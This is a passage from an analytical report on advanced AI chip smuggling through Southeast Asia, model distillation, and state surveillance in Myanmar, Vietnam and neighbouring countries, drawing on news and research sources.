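Investigators in several countries made cases public in 2026. The table draws on Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* and *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, and The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

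| Case | Goods | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Network allegedly linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | About 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, allegedly moved to China | Reuters could not verify the report, and three countries are investigating Megaspeed |
| US computer supplier accused of shipping through Malaysia and Singapore | Servers worth more than $300 million | US prosecutors charged the owner in October |
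| Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport | 72 servers in June and 30 in October | Customs suspects one syndicate but has not named the destination |
| Purchases from the Singapore company Aperia International | 917 servers in 41 transactions | Singapore has charged five people and six companies in the wider case |
| Server rack found in Shanghai | 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips | The manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced it to a Malaysian buyer |

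The Shanghai rack shows how new smuggled hardware can be. Gigabyte delivered it to Malaysia in late 2025, with the required export permits and a signed promise not to resell it to restricted destinations. By November 2026 it was in China. The chips in the alleged Megaspeed shipments were older and included some A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

Malaysia and Singapore appear in most of the cases of physical smuggling. Thailand appears mainly as a place to rent chips, although Megaspeed has a subsidiary there. Local laws leave gaps. Malaysia requires a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, but not to bring them in. Singapore does not enforce American export controls, although it prosecutes companies that lie to suppliers or customs officers.

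On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, in which chips pass through several buyers after leaving Nvidia. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken US export law. Nvidia had stopped selling to one customer, Megaspeed, after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. Huang said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating.

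Senators from both parties were sceptical of Huang's account. Nvidia's top lawyer had contradicted parts of it in a closed session the day before, according to lawmakers quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Huang's testimony confirms that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how much.

Smuggling accounts for only part of China's supply of advanced chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the hearing that Nvidia had sold China nearly a million of them, about four times the number in the alleged Megaspeed shipments. The Trump administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*.

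No police force is identified as the final user in any of these cases. A narrow system may need so few chips that export controls could hardly stop it. *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*, in Hürriyet Daily News, cites a CNBC report that the Chinese satellite company Chang Guang trained an image-analysis model on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. CNBC also linked the company's satellite technology to Iranian surveillance of American bases. Nvidia sold A800s until 2023, and it is unclear when Chang Guang bought its chips.

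### Copying and theft of models

*Distillation* is training one model on another's answers. Developers often distill their own models but forbid competitors from doing so. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

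Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign developers can pass the copied abilities on to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies. Because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their models, other governments could also benefit. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in stricter rules against them. EconoTimes notes that the accusations do not show how common copying is in China's AI industry.

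It is also unclear how long after the original model a copy gains the same ability. A copy can't contain more information than the answers it was trained on, and training takes time. The average seven-month lag of Chinese models already reflects any gains from copying. Without copying, the lag might have been much longer or nearly the same.

The Chinese companies are accused of copying models' answers, not of stealing weights, which would be more valuable. A thief would have the whole model as it was on the day of the theft and could remove its safeguards. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, but a developer could not switch off a stolen copy. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would not receive the developer's next one.

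### Whether a foreign supplier restrains a ruler

A ruler who buys AI abroad depends less on local soldiers and officials and more on a foreign company and its government. This dependence might protect the public if the supplier refused to help with repression. It might also give a foreign government leverage over the country without restraining its ruler.

A supplier can restrain a ruler only if it objects to the repression, can stop the system and is hard to replace. Few suppliers seem to object. Of the 23 American companies in the trade data, three had published policies restricting such exports. IBM's depended on the type of regime, Microsoft's covered sales to police departments, and Google's covered all governments. Chinese companies sold more surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies in years of unrest, when those governments were most likely to use it against protesters.

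A supplier's ability to stop a government from using its technology depends on the product. A developer can close an account in minutes, but installed cameras may keep working for years after the seller leaves, and no one can recall an open-weight model. Governments can also replace a camera supplier more easily than a supplier of the most advanced chips, because many companies sell cameras and few make those chips.

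The events of November 2026 show how much control a supplier can have over buyers with few alternatives. After the new American rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia* reports that Aolani, a Singapore company, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, but its bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit. A Malaysian deputy minister said the government had directed data centres that use advanced chips to follow the American rule.

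The United States wanted to keep computing power from China, so it applied the same restrictions to Malaysia, which V-Dem rates as an electoral democracy, as to Singapore and Thailand, which it rates as electoral autocracies. How these governments treat their citizens played no part. The restrictions threatened data-centre businesses but did not disable any police cameras, and a government could satisfy Washington by checking who rents the chips while continuing to watch the opposition.

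China could use its position similarly. Global Voices argues that China's digital projects abroad make partner countries more dependent on Chinese technology. Beijing might threaten to withhold updates or licences from a government that sided with the United States, but there is little reason to expect it to do the same to a government that arrested protesters. Beijing might even help a friendly ruler stay in power, since a new government could choose other suppliers.

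Rulers can reduce a supplier's power over them by buying from more than one country, as Iran has done with facial recognition from China and Russia. This protects them if one foreign government wants to cut them off, and it also makes it harder for a supplier with scruples to restrain them.

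## Myanmar and Vietnam: military rule and one-party rule

V-Dem classifies both Myanmar and Vietnam as closed autocracies, and neither government has frontier AI. Both have recently built national identity databases that cover almost everyone in the country. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and has fought a civil war since. Vietnam's Communist Party has ruled the whole country since the mid-1970s and faces no armed opposition.

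Much of what outsiders know about surveillance in Myanmar comes from activists and the resistance, who may overstate how powerful it is. Such exaggeration can also help the military by frightening people. Vietnam's state media describe the government's plans in detail, but critics inside the country risk prison and those abroad can't inspect the systems.

### A traveller at a checkpoint in Myanmar

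In 2022 Myanmar's immigration ministry began copying its paper identity records into a national database, which it claimed would cover 52 million people. Officials have also been scanning the fingerprints, faces and irises of people over the age of 10, who then receive a ten-digit identity number. The database marks the people the authorities want to arrest. Officials at passport offices and airports have checked travellers against it since at least 2023, and police began to do so at road checkpoints in March 2025. The checkpoint system is most often called the Person Scrutinisation and Monitoring System (PSMS) in English.

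Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) describes one such check. Mee Mee, 32, had given up her medical studies to join the Civil Disobedience Movement, whose members refuse to work or study under the military. On 2 May 2025 she was on a bus from Yangon approaching Mawlamyine, in the south-east.

1. The driver's assistant told the passengers to put their phones away and asked for their identity cards.
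2. Checking everyone would have taken too long, so the police chose young men and women from areas where the resistance was strong, such as Rakhine and Magway.
3. A policeman at a table entered details from their cards into a tablet, which police can connect to the national database.
4. The check caused no one on the bus any trouble, and the journey continued.

According to reports that Frontier Myanmar collected, police stopped two women and a man in separate checks in mid-March and found that the database listed them for "financing terrorism". In late May, police arrested a university student in Shan State. The database listed her for the same offence, dated three years earlier, and she had not known about it.

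Some people pay to avoid the danger. Frontier Myanmar reports that a teacher in the disobedience movement gave a broker 70,000 kyat, about $16, to look up his record. The record didn't mention the movement, so he felt able to travel again. Burma News International's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* quotes a driver whose passenger was nearly arrested after soldiers searched her phone. They let her go when she paid them.

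### The 1,657 arrests

Many accounts of the system cite 1,657 arrests between 7 March and 21 May 2025. According to Human Rights Myanmar, a campaign group, the figure comes from the military, which claimed that PSMS had flagged that many "fugitives" whose images matched the database. Fulcrum's *Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism* (2026) gives the same figure and cites a local security specialist, who said that automated matches of names, numbers and faces appeared to have supported the arrests.

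Frontier Myanmar traces the figure of 1,657 to a report by Eleven Media about Mandalay Region alone. If that is right, the national total was probably higher. The figure also included alleged army and police deserters and people the authorities described as common criminals, so it is not a count of dissidents.

The number does not show that AI was involved either. According to Fulcrum, digital enforcement mainly targets about 50,000 people linked to the opposition, or roughly one in every 1,040 people in the database. If these people travelled as often as everyone else and an officer needed one minute to type in and check each card, finding one of them would take about 17 hours. Mandalay's police made about 22 arrests a day, which 48 officers working eight-hour shifts could manage by hand. The police would need fewer officers if they picked out young people from rebellious areas, or if the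 list also included ordinary criminals.

Face recognition that works could still make a large difference, because a camera can check everyone who walks past. The police would no longer have to choose between searching a few passengers and holding up the whole bus.

### Who built the system, and whether it uses AI

A traveller at a checkpoint in Shan State told a local news agency that soldiers were using Russian-made software, according to a report carried by Burma News International. The same outlet's report from Mon State names Huawei as the reported supplier. Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026) combines the two accounts, citing the Spring Revolution Database, a project that documents the military's crimes. The database describes a Russian application that uses facial recognition and biometric data from Huawei. Frontier Myanmar could not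 confirm any of these accounts, and by June 2025 the military had not officially commented on the technology.

The use of AI is just as uncertain. Human Rights Myanmar and the Myanmar Internet Project say that PSMS includes AI and face recognition, and Human Rights Myanmar adds that it can identify someone from a photo of their face alone. But Frontier Myanmar's sources said that officials were checking people's details against the database by hand. Several travellers' accounts support this. A young man in Mawlamyine, for example, said that soldiers took his identity-card number and looked it up on their phones.

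Biometric checks may vary by location. In *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase*, Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok (2026) mention reports of iris scans at roadside checkpoints, but write that the system's full impact is difficult to measure. According to Burma News International, an immigration official told a local news agency that staff at the Thai border match fingerprints and retina scans before issuing a pass.

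The well-documented part of PSMS is therefore a national wanted list that police can search from the roadside. This requires a database and a phone signal but no AI. Some checkpoints may use face recognition, but none of these accounts describes an arrest that depended on it.

The database has many errors. An immigration officer told Frontier Myanmar that staff often had to guess what the old paper forms said. A wanted person may get through a checkpoint because a clerk misread a name. Fulcrum describes the 52 million entries as biometric records, but Frontier Myanmar describes them as copies of paper files and says only that the number of people with scanned biometrics is "in the millions". The October 2024 census, which the military wanted to use to update the voter list, is also incomplete, missing about 20 million people.

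### Cameras and phone records

When Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, it took over and expanded the surveillance systems of the elected National League for Democracy government. That government had begun a safe city project with equipment from Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua, and Yangon had about 3,000 cameras before the coup. It had also introduced the registration of SIM cards under people's real names in 2016. In late 2020 phone companies had to install tools for intercepting calls and messages, which officials presented as a measure against crime. This is an unusually direct case of the inheritance problem, because power passed to the new rulers by force in a single day.

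It is less clear how the army uses the cameras. Fulcrum states that the authorities have arrested protesters after matching faces in camera footage to a database, but Burma News International's *HRM submission to UN says Myanmar junta building ‘digital dictatorship’* describes such matching only as alleged. Human Rights Myanmar also passes on allegations that cameras singled out members of ethnic minorities by their clothing, but gives no names or dates that would let others check them.

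There is stronger evidence about phone records, though requesting one customer's records requires no AI. *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), a report by the covert activist group Justice For Myanmar, summarises leaked documents from Telenor, the Norwegian company that owned one of the national networks at the time of the coup. The documents indicate that in 1,300 cases Telenor gave the military customers' traffic data or blocked their phones, and that 500 customers were at immediate risk of arrest. The group links data on phone use and location to the capture of two pro-democracy figures, Jimmy and Phyo Zeyar Thaw, whom the military later executed.

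### The firewall from Geedge Networks

In September 2025 Justice For Myanmar published its analysis of another leak, this time from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company whose co-founder helped create China's own internet censorship system. The files include source code, network diagrams and engineers' notes. They describe how the firewall works:

1. Equipment in an internet provider's data centre copies the traffic that passes through its fibre-optic cables.
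2. Geedge's machines inspect the traffic and try to recognise the website or app it belongs to, a method called *deep packet inspection*.
3. They block whatever the rules forbid and record information about the rest.
4. Officials in Yangon and the capital, Naypyidaw, can see these records and change the rules for every provider at once.

According to the files, Geedge's equipment is in 26 data centres belonging to 13 companies. Geedge gave the authorities a list of 55 apps to block first, including the messaging app Signal and several virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship. The system can also follow one person's traffic and estimate their location from the nearest phone mast. Geedge claims it can decrypt some traffic. When it can't, the system still records which services a person uses and when.

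The leak is good evidence of what the military bought and where engineers installed it. Frontiir, a large internet provider with funding from British, Norwegian and Danish development agencies, denied having the equipment, but Justice For Myanmar and its technical partner, InterSecLab, concluded from the files that the denial was false. The owner of ATOM, formerly Telenor's network, would neither confirm nor deny that such systems exist.

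The leak is weaker evidence about arrests. Justice For Myanmar warns that the firewall exposes 33.4 million people, but that is the number of Myanmar's internet users, not the number of people who have been watched. The group argues that the military can use the system to track down and kill its opponents, but the report links the victims it names to Telenor's records and other sources, not to the firewall.

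The firewall's effect on speech is easier to see. Human Rights Myanmar counted about four million fewer social media interactions within a few months of the military starting a nationwide block on VPNs in May 2024. More than 300 large Facebook pages lost about 30% of their engagement. These figures can't separate people who lost access from those who became afraid to post.

The military depends on its supplier, Geedge, to keep the firewall working. Geedge provided monthly updates and technicians during a three-year warranty, after which it expected the ministry to pay for support that includes two engineers in Myanmar. Vietnam's government also has a stake in the network, through state companies that part-own two of the 13 companies in the files. Viettel, which belongs to Vietnam's defence ministry, part-owns Mytel, and another state company part-owns StreamNet.

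### What the war shows about surveillance

By late 2023 Myanmar's military had said that its digital records covered nearly the whole population. In the same months it lost large areas of the country to its armed opponents. The records gave it people's names and birthplaces, but this information did little to stop forces that already held territory.

This kind of surveillance works only where police can operate on the ground. ACLED, a group that records political violence around the world, reports in *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026) that targeted arrests and abductions are most common in Yangon, Ayeyarwady and Mandalay, which the military controls tightly. It expects that more people would be arrested or abducted if the army captured more territory.

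The army often turns off the internet where its control is weaker. Burma News International's *Military Junta Increasingly Uses Surveillance Technology to Suppress Controlled States and Regions* cites a count of up to 357 shutdowns in such areas since the coup, and Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok report prolonged blackouts in more than 130 of the country's 330 townships. Blackouts make it harder for the resistance to communicate, but they also leave the firewall with no traffic to record.

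The army has used much cruder methods to regain ground. ACLED describes ground assaults with air and drone support, the burning of villages, and more than a dozen mass killings in the first half of 2026 that killed over 450 civilians. ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support* also stresses the help the army received from abroad. In 2025 the army recaptured the towns of Thabeikkyin, Singu and Madaya in Mandalay Region, according to DVB's *Military counteroffensive against People’s Defense Force shifts from Mandalay to Sagaing* (2026).

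The army has not stopped armed attacks even in Yangon, the most closely watched city. Burma News International reports that urban guerrillas attacked a military post there on the night of 14 March, more than five years after the coup, and injured two soldiers. ACLED recorded 79 incidents in which resistance groups disrupted the elections of December 2025 and January 2026, and the groups prevented voting in several places. Voting went ahead elsewhere, and the coup's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, became civilian president in April.

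Surveillance may do more to suppress peaceful criticism. ACLED cites military data showing more than 20,000 detentions for online content between 2024 and May 2026. Independent counts are much lower. The monitoring group Data for Myanmar found nearly 1,500 such arrests from 2022 to 2024, and the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners counted 30,426 political arrests of all kinds in five years. These counts cover different periods, and the military may include short detentions that monitors never hear about. It may also exaggerate to frighten people. ACLED adds that military supporters search social media for critics, so people still do some of the work that AI could do.

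The army also uses the database to control its own manpower. Conscription began in February 2024, and an accurate population register makes it easier to find young people who avoid it. Alleged deserters were among the people police arrested in Mandalay. If soldiers know that any checkpoint may identify them, deserting becomes more dangerous. This would strengthen the ruler's hold on the forces without replacing any soldiers with machines, but that is an inference, since none of these reports measures whether desertion has fallen.

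### How Vietnam's police came to run its data

Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security runs the police, issues identity cards and has kept the national population database since long before the current laws. Its power grew after To Lam, its former minister, became the Communist Party's general secretary in August 2024. Trường An (2026), in *Việt Nam 2025*, writes that the police's role has clearly expanded since then and that observers have called the ministry a "super-ministry".

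Some of the police ministry's new powers came from the information ministry, which had shared responsibility for the internet until the government abolished it in early 2025. The police ministry then drafted a cybersecurity law to replace two older ones. Piemwichai, in *Draft of Vietnam's Consolidated 2025 Cybersecurity Law Released*, describes the draft as part of a wider effort to give the ministry sole authority over cybersecurity and data protection. The same ministry would therefore investigate citizens and supervise the protection of their data.

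The ministry also runs National Data Centre No. 1, which opened near Hanoi on 18 August 2025 under a police general. By the end of that year it had combined 157 million datasets from 16 databases, according to VietnamPlus's *National Data Centre No.1 to help accelerate digital transformation*. To Lam called the centre the "brain" and "heart" of the country's digital transformation. He also acknowledged that the data was not yet good enough and that Vietnam had limited control over core technologies.

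A police department operates the identity system, VNeID, an app that people use for public services, official documents and payments. By July 2026 it had more than 102 million identity records and 71.5 million activated accounts, according to Biometric Update's *Vietnam approves national digital transformation strategy through 2030*. Biometric Update's *Vietnam drafts new law to strengthen electronic identification* reports that officials had also matched more than 92 million phone subscribers with the population database by April.

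Together, these links could let police identify an anonymous critic in a few steps. Police would ask a social network for the phone number behind an account, then look up that number in the population database to find the person's name and address. They might then request bank or travel records. Police could do this for a few accounts without AI, but AI could help them choose which of millions of accounts to investigate.

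### Five rules on data and identity

Vietnam built the legal basis for these links in about two years. The table is based on Project88's *New restrictions on freedom of expression in Vietnam* (2025), MLex's *Vietnam passes revised cybersecurity law, retains data localization rules* (2025), Viet Nam News' *Law on Cybersecurity provides important legal foundation*, and VietNamNet's *Từ tháng 7/2027, tài khoản mạng xã hội phải được xác thực*.

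| Rule | Date | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Decree 147 | Issued November 2024 | Social networks verify users by phone or identity number and give the government user data on request |
| Data Law | Passed November 2024, in force July 2025 | Organisations give state agencies data without the consent of the people concerned in certain cases, such as emergencies and threats to national security |
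| Cybersecurity Law | Passed 10 December 2025, in force July 2026 | Companies give user information to the police ministry on request, and remove illegal content within 24 hours, or six in a national security emergency |
| Directive 57 | Issued 31 December 2025 | Social networks verify every user's identity, and the police ministry connects the population database to online accounts |
| Law on Electronic Identification and Authentication | Passed 20 November 2026, in force July 2027 | People link their accounts in 12 fields, including social networks and banking, to their national electronic identity |

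The cybersecurity law also requires online service providers to identify their users' IP addresses, as The Vietnamese Magazine's *The Quiet Passing of Việt Nam's 2025 Cybersecurity Law* (2025) explains. An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection. Police can match it to the internet provider's records to find the subscriber, even if the social media account uses a false name.

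The Communist Party's Secretariat, not the legislature, issued Directive 57. Viet Nam News' *Party Secretariat requires mandatory identity verification for social media users* (2026) reports that the directive called for fast technical connections through which companies would supply evidence for criminal investigations. *Emphasising digital responsibility*, an article in the party newspaper Nhân Dân, explains that the aim is both to check accounts and to create a single system that identifies citizens, phone subscribers and internet addresses.

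Less than 11 months later, the National Assembly made identity checks for social media users part of the electronic identity law, which passed with 473 of 478 deputies in favour, according to VietnamPlus' *Lawmakers pass four laws on national security*. No independent court or opposition party in Vietnam can block a measure that the ruling party's leadership wants, whereas American officials had to defend their treatment of Anthropic before two courts.

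### The government's aims and its critics' reading

The government presents the identity law as a way to fight fraud. Introducing it to the assembly in October, the minister of public security, Luong Tam Quang, said it would help eliminate anonymous SIM cards and fake accounts, and counter AI-made images that can fool identity checks (Viet Nam News, *Public security ministry proposes new law to tackle online fraud*). People would also have to submit fewer documents, because agencies would share the information they already hold.

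Quang has promised that agencies will collect as little data as possible and get people's consent, and that the system will not copy the content of transactions. Under the final law, an AI system that checks identities must pass an independent test of its accuracy and bias before use, and its operator must keep a record of its decisions, according to CafeF's *Nghiêm cấm mua bán, cho thuê danh tính điện tử* (2026). These requirements are stricter than any known to apply at Myanmar's checkpoints. However, the law also allows state agencies to limit people's control over their own data.

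People also have little choice about consenting when they need a verified account to bank or use social media. Biometric Update's *Vietnam mandates digital ID checks for social media, banking, ecommerce* notes that the consent rule applies unless another law provides otherwise, and that identity check results must be kept for at least five years. Even without the content of a transaction, these records could show which services a person used and when.

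The July draft of Vietnam's electronic ID law covered people, objects, and online "events, transactions, and behaviors." Hoàng (2026) warned in *Việt Nam’s Draft Electronic ID Law Could Track Every Facebook ‘Like’* that the ministry could link every digital interaction to a citizen's identity. According to Biometric Update's *Vietnam considers digital identity law for assets, data and transactions*, the draft would have tied each event or transaction to its participants, time, and place.

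The final law still lists events, transactions and behaviours among the things that can receive an electronic identity, VietNamNet reports, but that doesn't mean police will record every "like". When Quang explained the draft in November, he said the government would list what state agencies must identify and set a timetable for doing so, according to Viet Nam News' *Electronic identification must go hand in hand with privacy protection*. Hoàng's warning is a possible reading of the law, and how much of it comes true will depend on the regulations.

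Critics have a stronger case on the cybersecurity law, because it explicitly bans political speech. Biometric Update's *Vietnam passes sweeping internet oversight, cybersecurity law* reports that the prohibited content includes propaganda that "distorts or defames the government" and the denial of revolutionary achievements. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Vietnam Tightens Online Speech Controls as Cyber Law Takes Effect* calls the law "only nominally about cybersecurity". A system that connects accounts to people will help police find critics as easily as fraudsters, even if the government sincerely wants to stop online fraud.

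### Whether the data has led to an arrest

An official defended Decree 147 by saying that verification helps the authorities find "the real identity behind the account" (The Diplomat, 2025). Activists fear being identified in this way. Nguyen Hoang Vi, a blogger in Ho Chi Minh City, told journalists that many people work for human rights quietly and that the decree might lead them to censor themselves (Taipei Times, 2024).

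No well-documented case has emerged of police using VNeID or the national data centre to identify a dissident. Project88, The Vietnamese Magazine and the activists describe what the rules allow and report many arrests for online speech, but they do not trace any arrest to this data.

One reason may be that police often don't need an identity check, because they already know who the author is. Huy Duc, one of Vietnam's best-known journalists, wrote openly about corruption and control of the media, and police arrested him in June 2024, before any of the five rules existed. Much of the system is also new. A separate decree gives people with accounts on Vietnamese social networks until 31 December 2026 to link them to VNeID, and the identity law takes effect six months later.

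Secrecy could also hide such cases, since Vietnamese police rarely have to explain in public how they identified a suspect. The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred. An indictment that cited VNeID records, or a leak like the one from Telenor, would be much better evidence that one had. For now, the risk to anonymous critics has to be inferred from what the system can do and how the government already treats critics who use their own names.

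### A civil war and a secure party

Myanmar's rulers bought surveillance tools while fighting to stay in power. Vietnam's rulers have faced no comparable threat and have built most of their tools at home.

| | Myanmar | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Identity records | About 52 million, many copied from faulty paper files | About 102 million |
| Source of the technology | Chinese companies and possibly Russian developers | The police ministry, with some dependence on foreign providers |
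| Control of territory | Partial | Complete |
| Best evidence of use against opponents | Arrests from a searchable wanted list | No known arrest from the identity system |
| Main uncertainty | How much AI contributes | How police use the data |

Myanmar shows that surveillance can help a government control cities without giving it control of the countryside. The army has stayed in power for almost six years, but air power, conscription and foreign help could explain this even if the PSMS surveillance system contributed nothing. PSMS probably makes it harder to organise opposition in Yangon or desert the army, but it is unknown whether this has made the army less likely to lose power.

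Any effect of Vietnam's identity system on the party's survival will be hard to detect, because the party was secure before it built the system. If the party had a 1% chance of losing power each year and the system halved that chance, its chance of surviving the next 20 years would rise from 82% to 90%. The party would probably still be in power in 2046 with or without the system.

The system could have an earlier effect on who holds power within the party. Vietnam's leaders have long shared authority among the party, the government, the police and the army. The police ministry now has data on officials and ordinary citizens, and its priority databases include land, business and finance. A leader with the ministry's loyalty could use them to find a rival's hidden property and start a corruption case. That could entrench one leader even if the party's position stayed the same. The army is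 still some check on the police, since the defence ministry shares responsibility for data security. There is no evidence that anyone has used the data centre this way.

Neither government needed frontier AI for any of this, but better AI would probably help Vietnam more. Its strategy for 2026 to 2030 calls for provincial operations centres to use AI for forecasting and monitoring, and its police ministry wants to use the national data centre to train Vietnamese models, according to *National Data Center requested to master core technologies* (2026), an article on the ministry's website. Vietnam has about 100 million people, and by the earlier estimate, reading everyone's messages in a country that size might cost $8,000 a day. The main obstacle would be getting the messages, since many Vietnamese use foreign apps, some of which encrypt messages.

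Myanmar's army would have more trouble using AI on the whole population, because its records contain many errors and much of the country is offline. It could still use an open-weight model to search the phones it seizes, which soldiers and police already search by hand. In April 2025 a court sentenced the journalist Than Htike Myint to five years in prison because his phone contained the contact details of opposition fighters, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026).

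## Southeast Asia compared: capacity, use and results

Myanmar and Vietnam differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of surveillance technology. The other nine countries of Southeast Asia include two democracies, an absolute monarchy and one of the richest states in the world, and their governments buy much of their equipment from the same companies. *Retooling Democratic Good Governance* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described Chinese technology companies as emerging dominant players in the region. These companies sold to the strained democracies of Indonesia and the Philippines as well as to Thailand's military-led government. If governments with similar equipment treat their citizens differently, the equipment can't be the whole explanation.

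### Capacity and restraint

*How Means for Digital Repression in Southeast Asia Have Unfolded* (Sriyai, 2024) compares what the region's governments can do online with what they actually do. The data come from the Digital Society Project, which asks experts to rate how well each government can filter websites, shut down the internet and monitor social media, and separately how often it does so. The data cover every country in the region except Brunei from 2010 to 2023.

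Most governments became more capable over that period, especially after 2015. Sriyai found no clear divide between rich and poor countries, or between types of regime. Myanmar, then the poorest member of the regional bloc ASEAN, had almost the same ability to filter and shut down the internet as Singapore, the richest, and a greater ability to monitor social media. Sriyai argues that governments build this capacity when they feel threatened, whatever their country's income.

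However, none of the ratings measures AI, and they may partly reflect behaviour. Experts can't inspect a ministry's equipment, so they may judge a government capable because they have seen it block websites. Filtering also requires little technical capacity, since an official can order internet providers to block a site. Myanmar's rating was already close to Singapore's in 2023, a year before the country blocked VPNs nationwide. *Myanmar freedom on the net 2025* (2025), by Freedom House, an American group that rates countries' freedom, treats that block and the traffic-inspection equipment behind it as a shift from basic to advanced digital repression.

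Most of these governments rarely use their bluntest tools, such as internet shutdowns. Sriyai thinks they weigh the economic cost, and used an online calculator to estimate it for a one-day shutdown in each country. The table sets those estimates beside V-Dem's regime types for 2025 and Freedom House's internet freedom scores for 2023, which run from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free).

| Country | Regime type | Internet freedom | Output lost in a one-day shutdown |
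|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Electoral democracy | 61 | $6.5 million |
| Philippines | Electoral autocracy | 61 | $6.7 million |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 54 | $4.2 million |
| Indonesia | Electoral autocracy | 47 | $23.7 million |
| Cambodia | Electoral autocracy | 44 | $0.5 million |
| Thailand | Electoral autocracy | 39 | $8.9 million |
| Vietnam | Closed autocracy | 22 | $7.6 million |
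| Myanmar | Closed autocracy | 10 | $1.6 million |
| Laos | Closed autocracy | Not rated | $0.4 million |
| Timor-Leste | Electoral democracy | Not rated | Under $0.1 million |

The estimated losses are too small to explain much restraint alone. Indonesia's estimated loss is about 0.2% of its daily economic output. The calculator also puts the cost of blocking some services at 27% of the cost of a full shutdown in every country, so it seems to apply a fixed ratio rather than evidence about each economy. Singapore has more to lose than the table shows, because the calculator adds $10 million a day in lost foreign investment. Sriyai also mentions the risk of social tension, which may worry governments more than lost output, since a shutdown annoys millions of people who had no interest in politics.

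Myanmar's army kept shutting down and blocking the internet even though, by Sriyai's estimate, this had cost the country about $954 million in output by 2024. An army fighting for survival has more to gain from a shutdown than a secure government does. Most other governments in the region prefer to monitor social media quietly or spread their own messages, which disrupts the economy much less.

Internet freedom partly follows regime type, although capacity does not. The two closed autocracies with internet freedom scores rank lowest, and Malaysia ties for first. The link is partly circular because both ratings take account of free speech. Scores among the electoral autocracies also range from 39 to 61, so regime type leaves much of the variation unexplained.

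### Control of the network in Cambodia, Indonesia and the Philippines

Cambodia has spent more than five years planning a *national internet gateway*, a single state-controlled point through which all internet traffic into, out of and within the country would pass. *Cambodia issues decree on internet gateway amid opposition crackdown* (The Star, 2021) reported a decree on the plan in February 2021. The *Internet Impact Brief* on the plan, by the Internet Society (2022), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, says the gateway's official purposes include revenue collection, national security and the protection of "social order, culture, and tradition". Operators would have to help the authorities block connections that harm any of these. That wording could cover almost any criticism of the government.

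Internet providers had until 16 February 2022 to connect to Cambodia's national internet gateway. The government postponed the plan the day before, and The Cambodia Daily's *Cambodia postpones ‘national internet gateway’ plan due to COVID* reports that the official reason was COVID. No court or parliament stopped the plan, and the decree stayed in force. Freedom House's *Cambodia* cites documents from May 2025, seen by Nikkei Asia, in which the government assigned the work to the telecommunications ministry and a state-owned company.

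The delay gives Cambodians little security. In July 2025, Kyrgyzstan's president ordered all internet providers to send their international traffic through one state company from the following month (Vesteinsson, 2026, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*). The order was for one year, and the authorities proposed extending it when the year ended.

An internet gateway can block websites without AI, though AI could help sort the traffic. The gateway would affect everyone in Cambodia who uses the internet, but the government's opponents have the most to fear. Courts already jail opponents without the help of a gateway. In August 2024, a court sentenced Mer Seng Hor, a leader of the opposition Nation Power Party, to two and a half years in prison for criticising the government on Facebook under his own name.

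Indonesia has gone beyond planning and restricted internet access during protests. In August 2019 people in Papua, its easternmost region, protested after a crowd in the city of Surabaya racially abused Papuan students. The government slowed the region's mobile internet and then cut it off for about two weeks, and longer in some places. The restrictions involved no AI and affected everyone in the region, whether or not they had protested. Journalists' and free-speech groups sued, and in June 2020 a Jakarta court ruled the restrictions unlawful, months after the internet had been restored. In 2021 the Constitutional Court upheld the legal provision the government had relied on.

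Restricting the shutdown to Papua avoided most of the economic cost and spared the voters of Java, where more than half of Indonesians live. *Ressa's Nobel Highlights Declining Media, Internet Freedom in SE Asia*, a 2021 commentary, lists nine kinds of internet control and finds that Indonesia and Myanmar had used all nine, the Philippines and Vietnam six each, and Singapore two. The count treats a regional shutdown the same as a national one, so it doesn't mean Indonesians were as unfree as people in Myanmar. The Papua shutdown fits the pattern in Xinjiang, where the harshest measures also fell on a minority.

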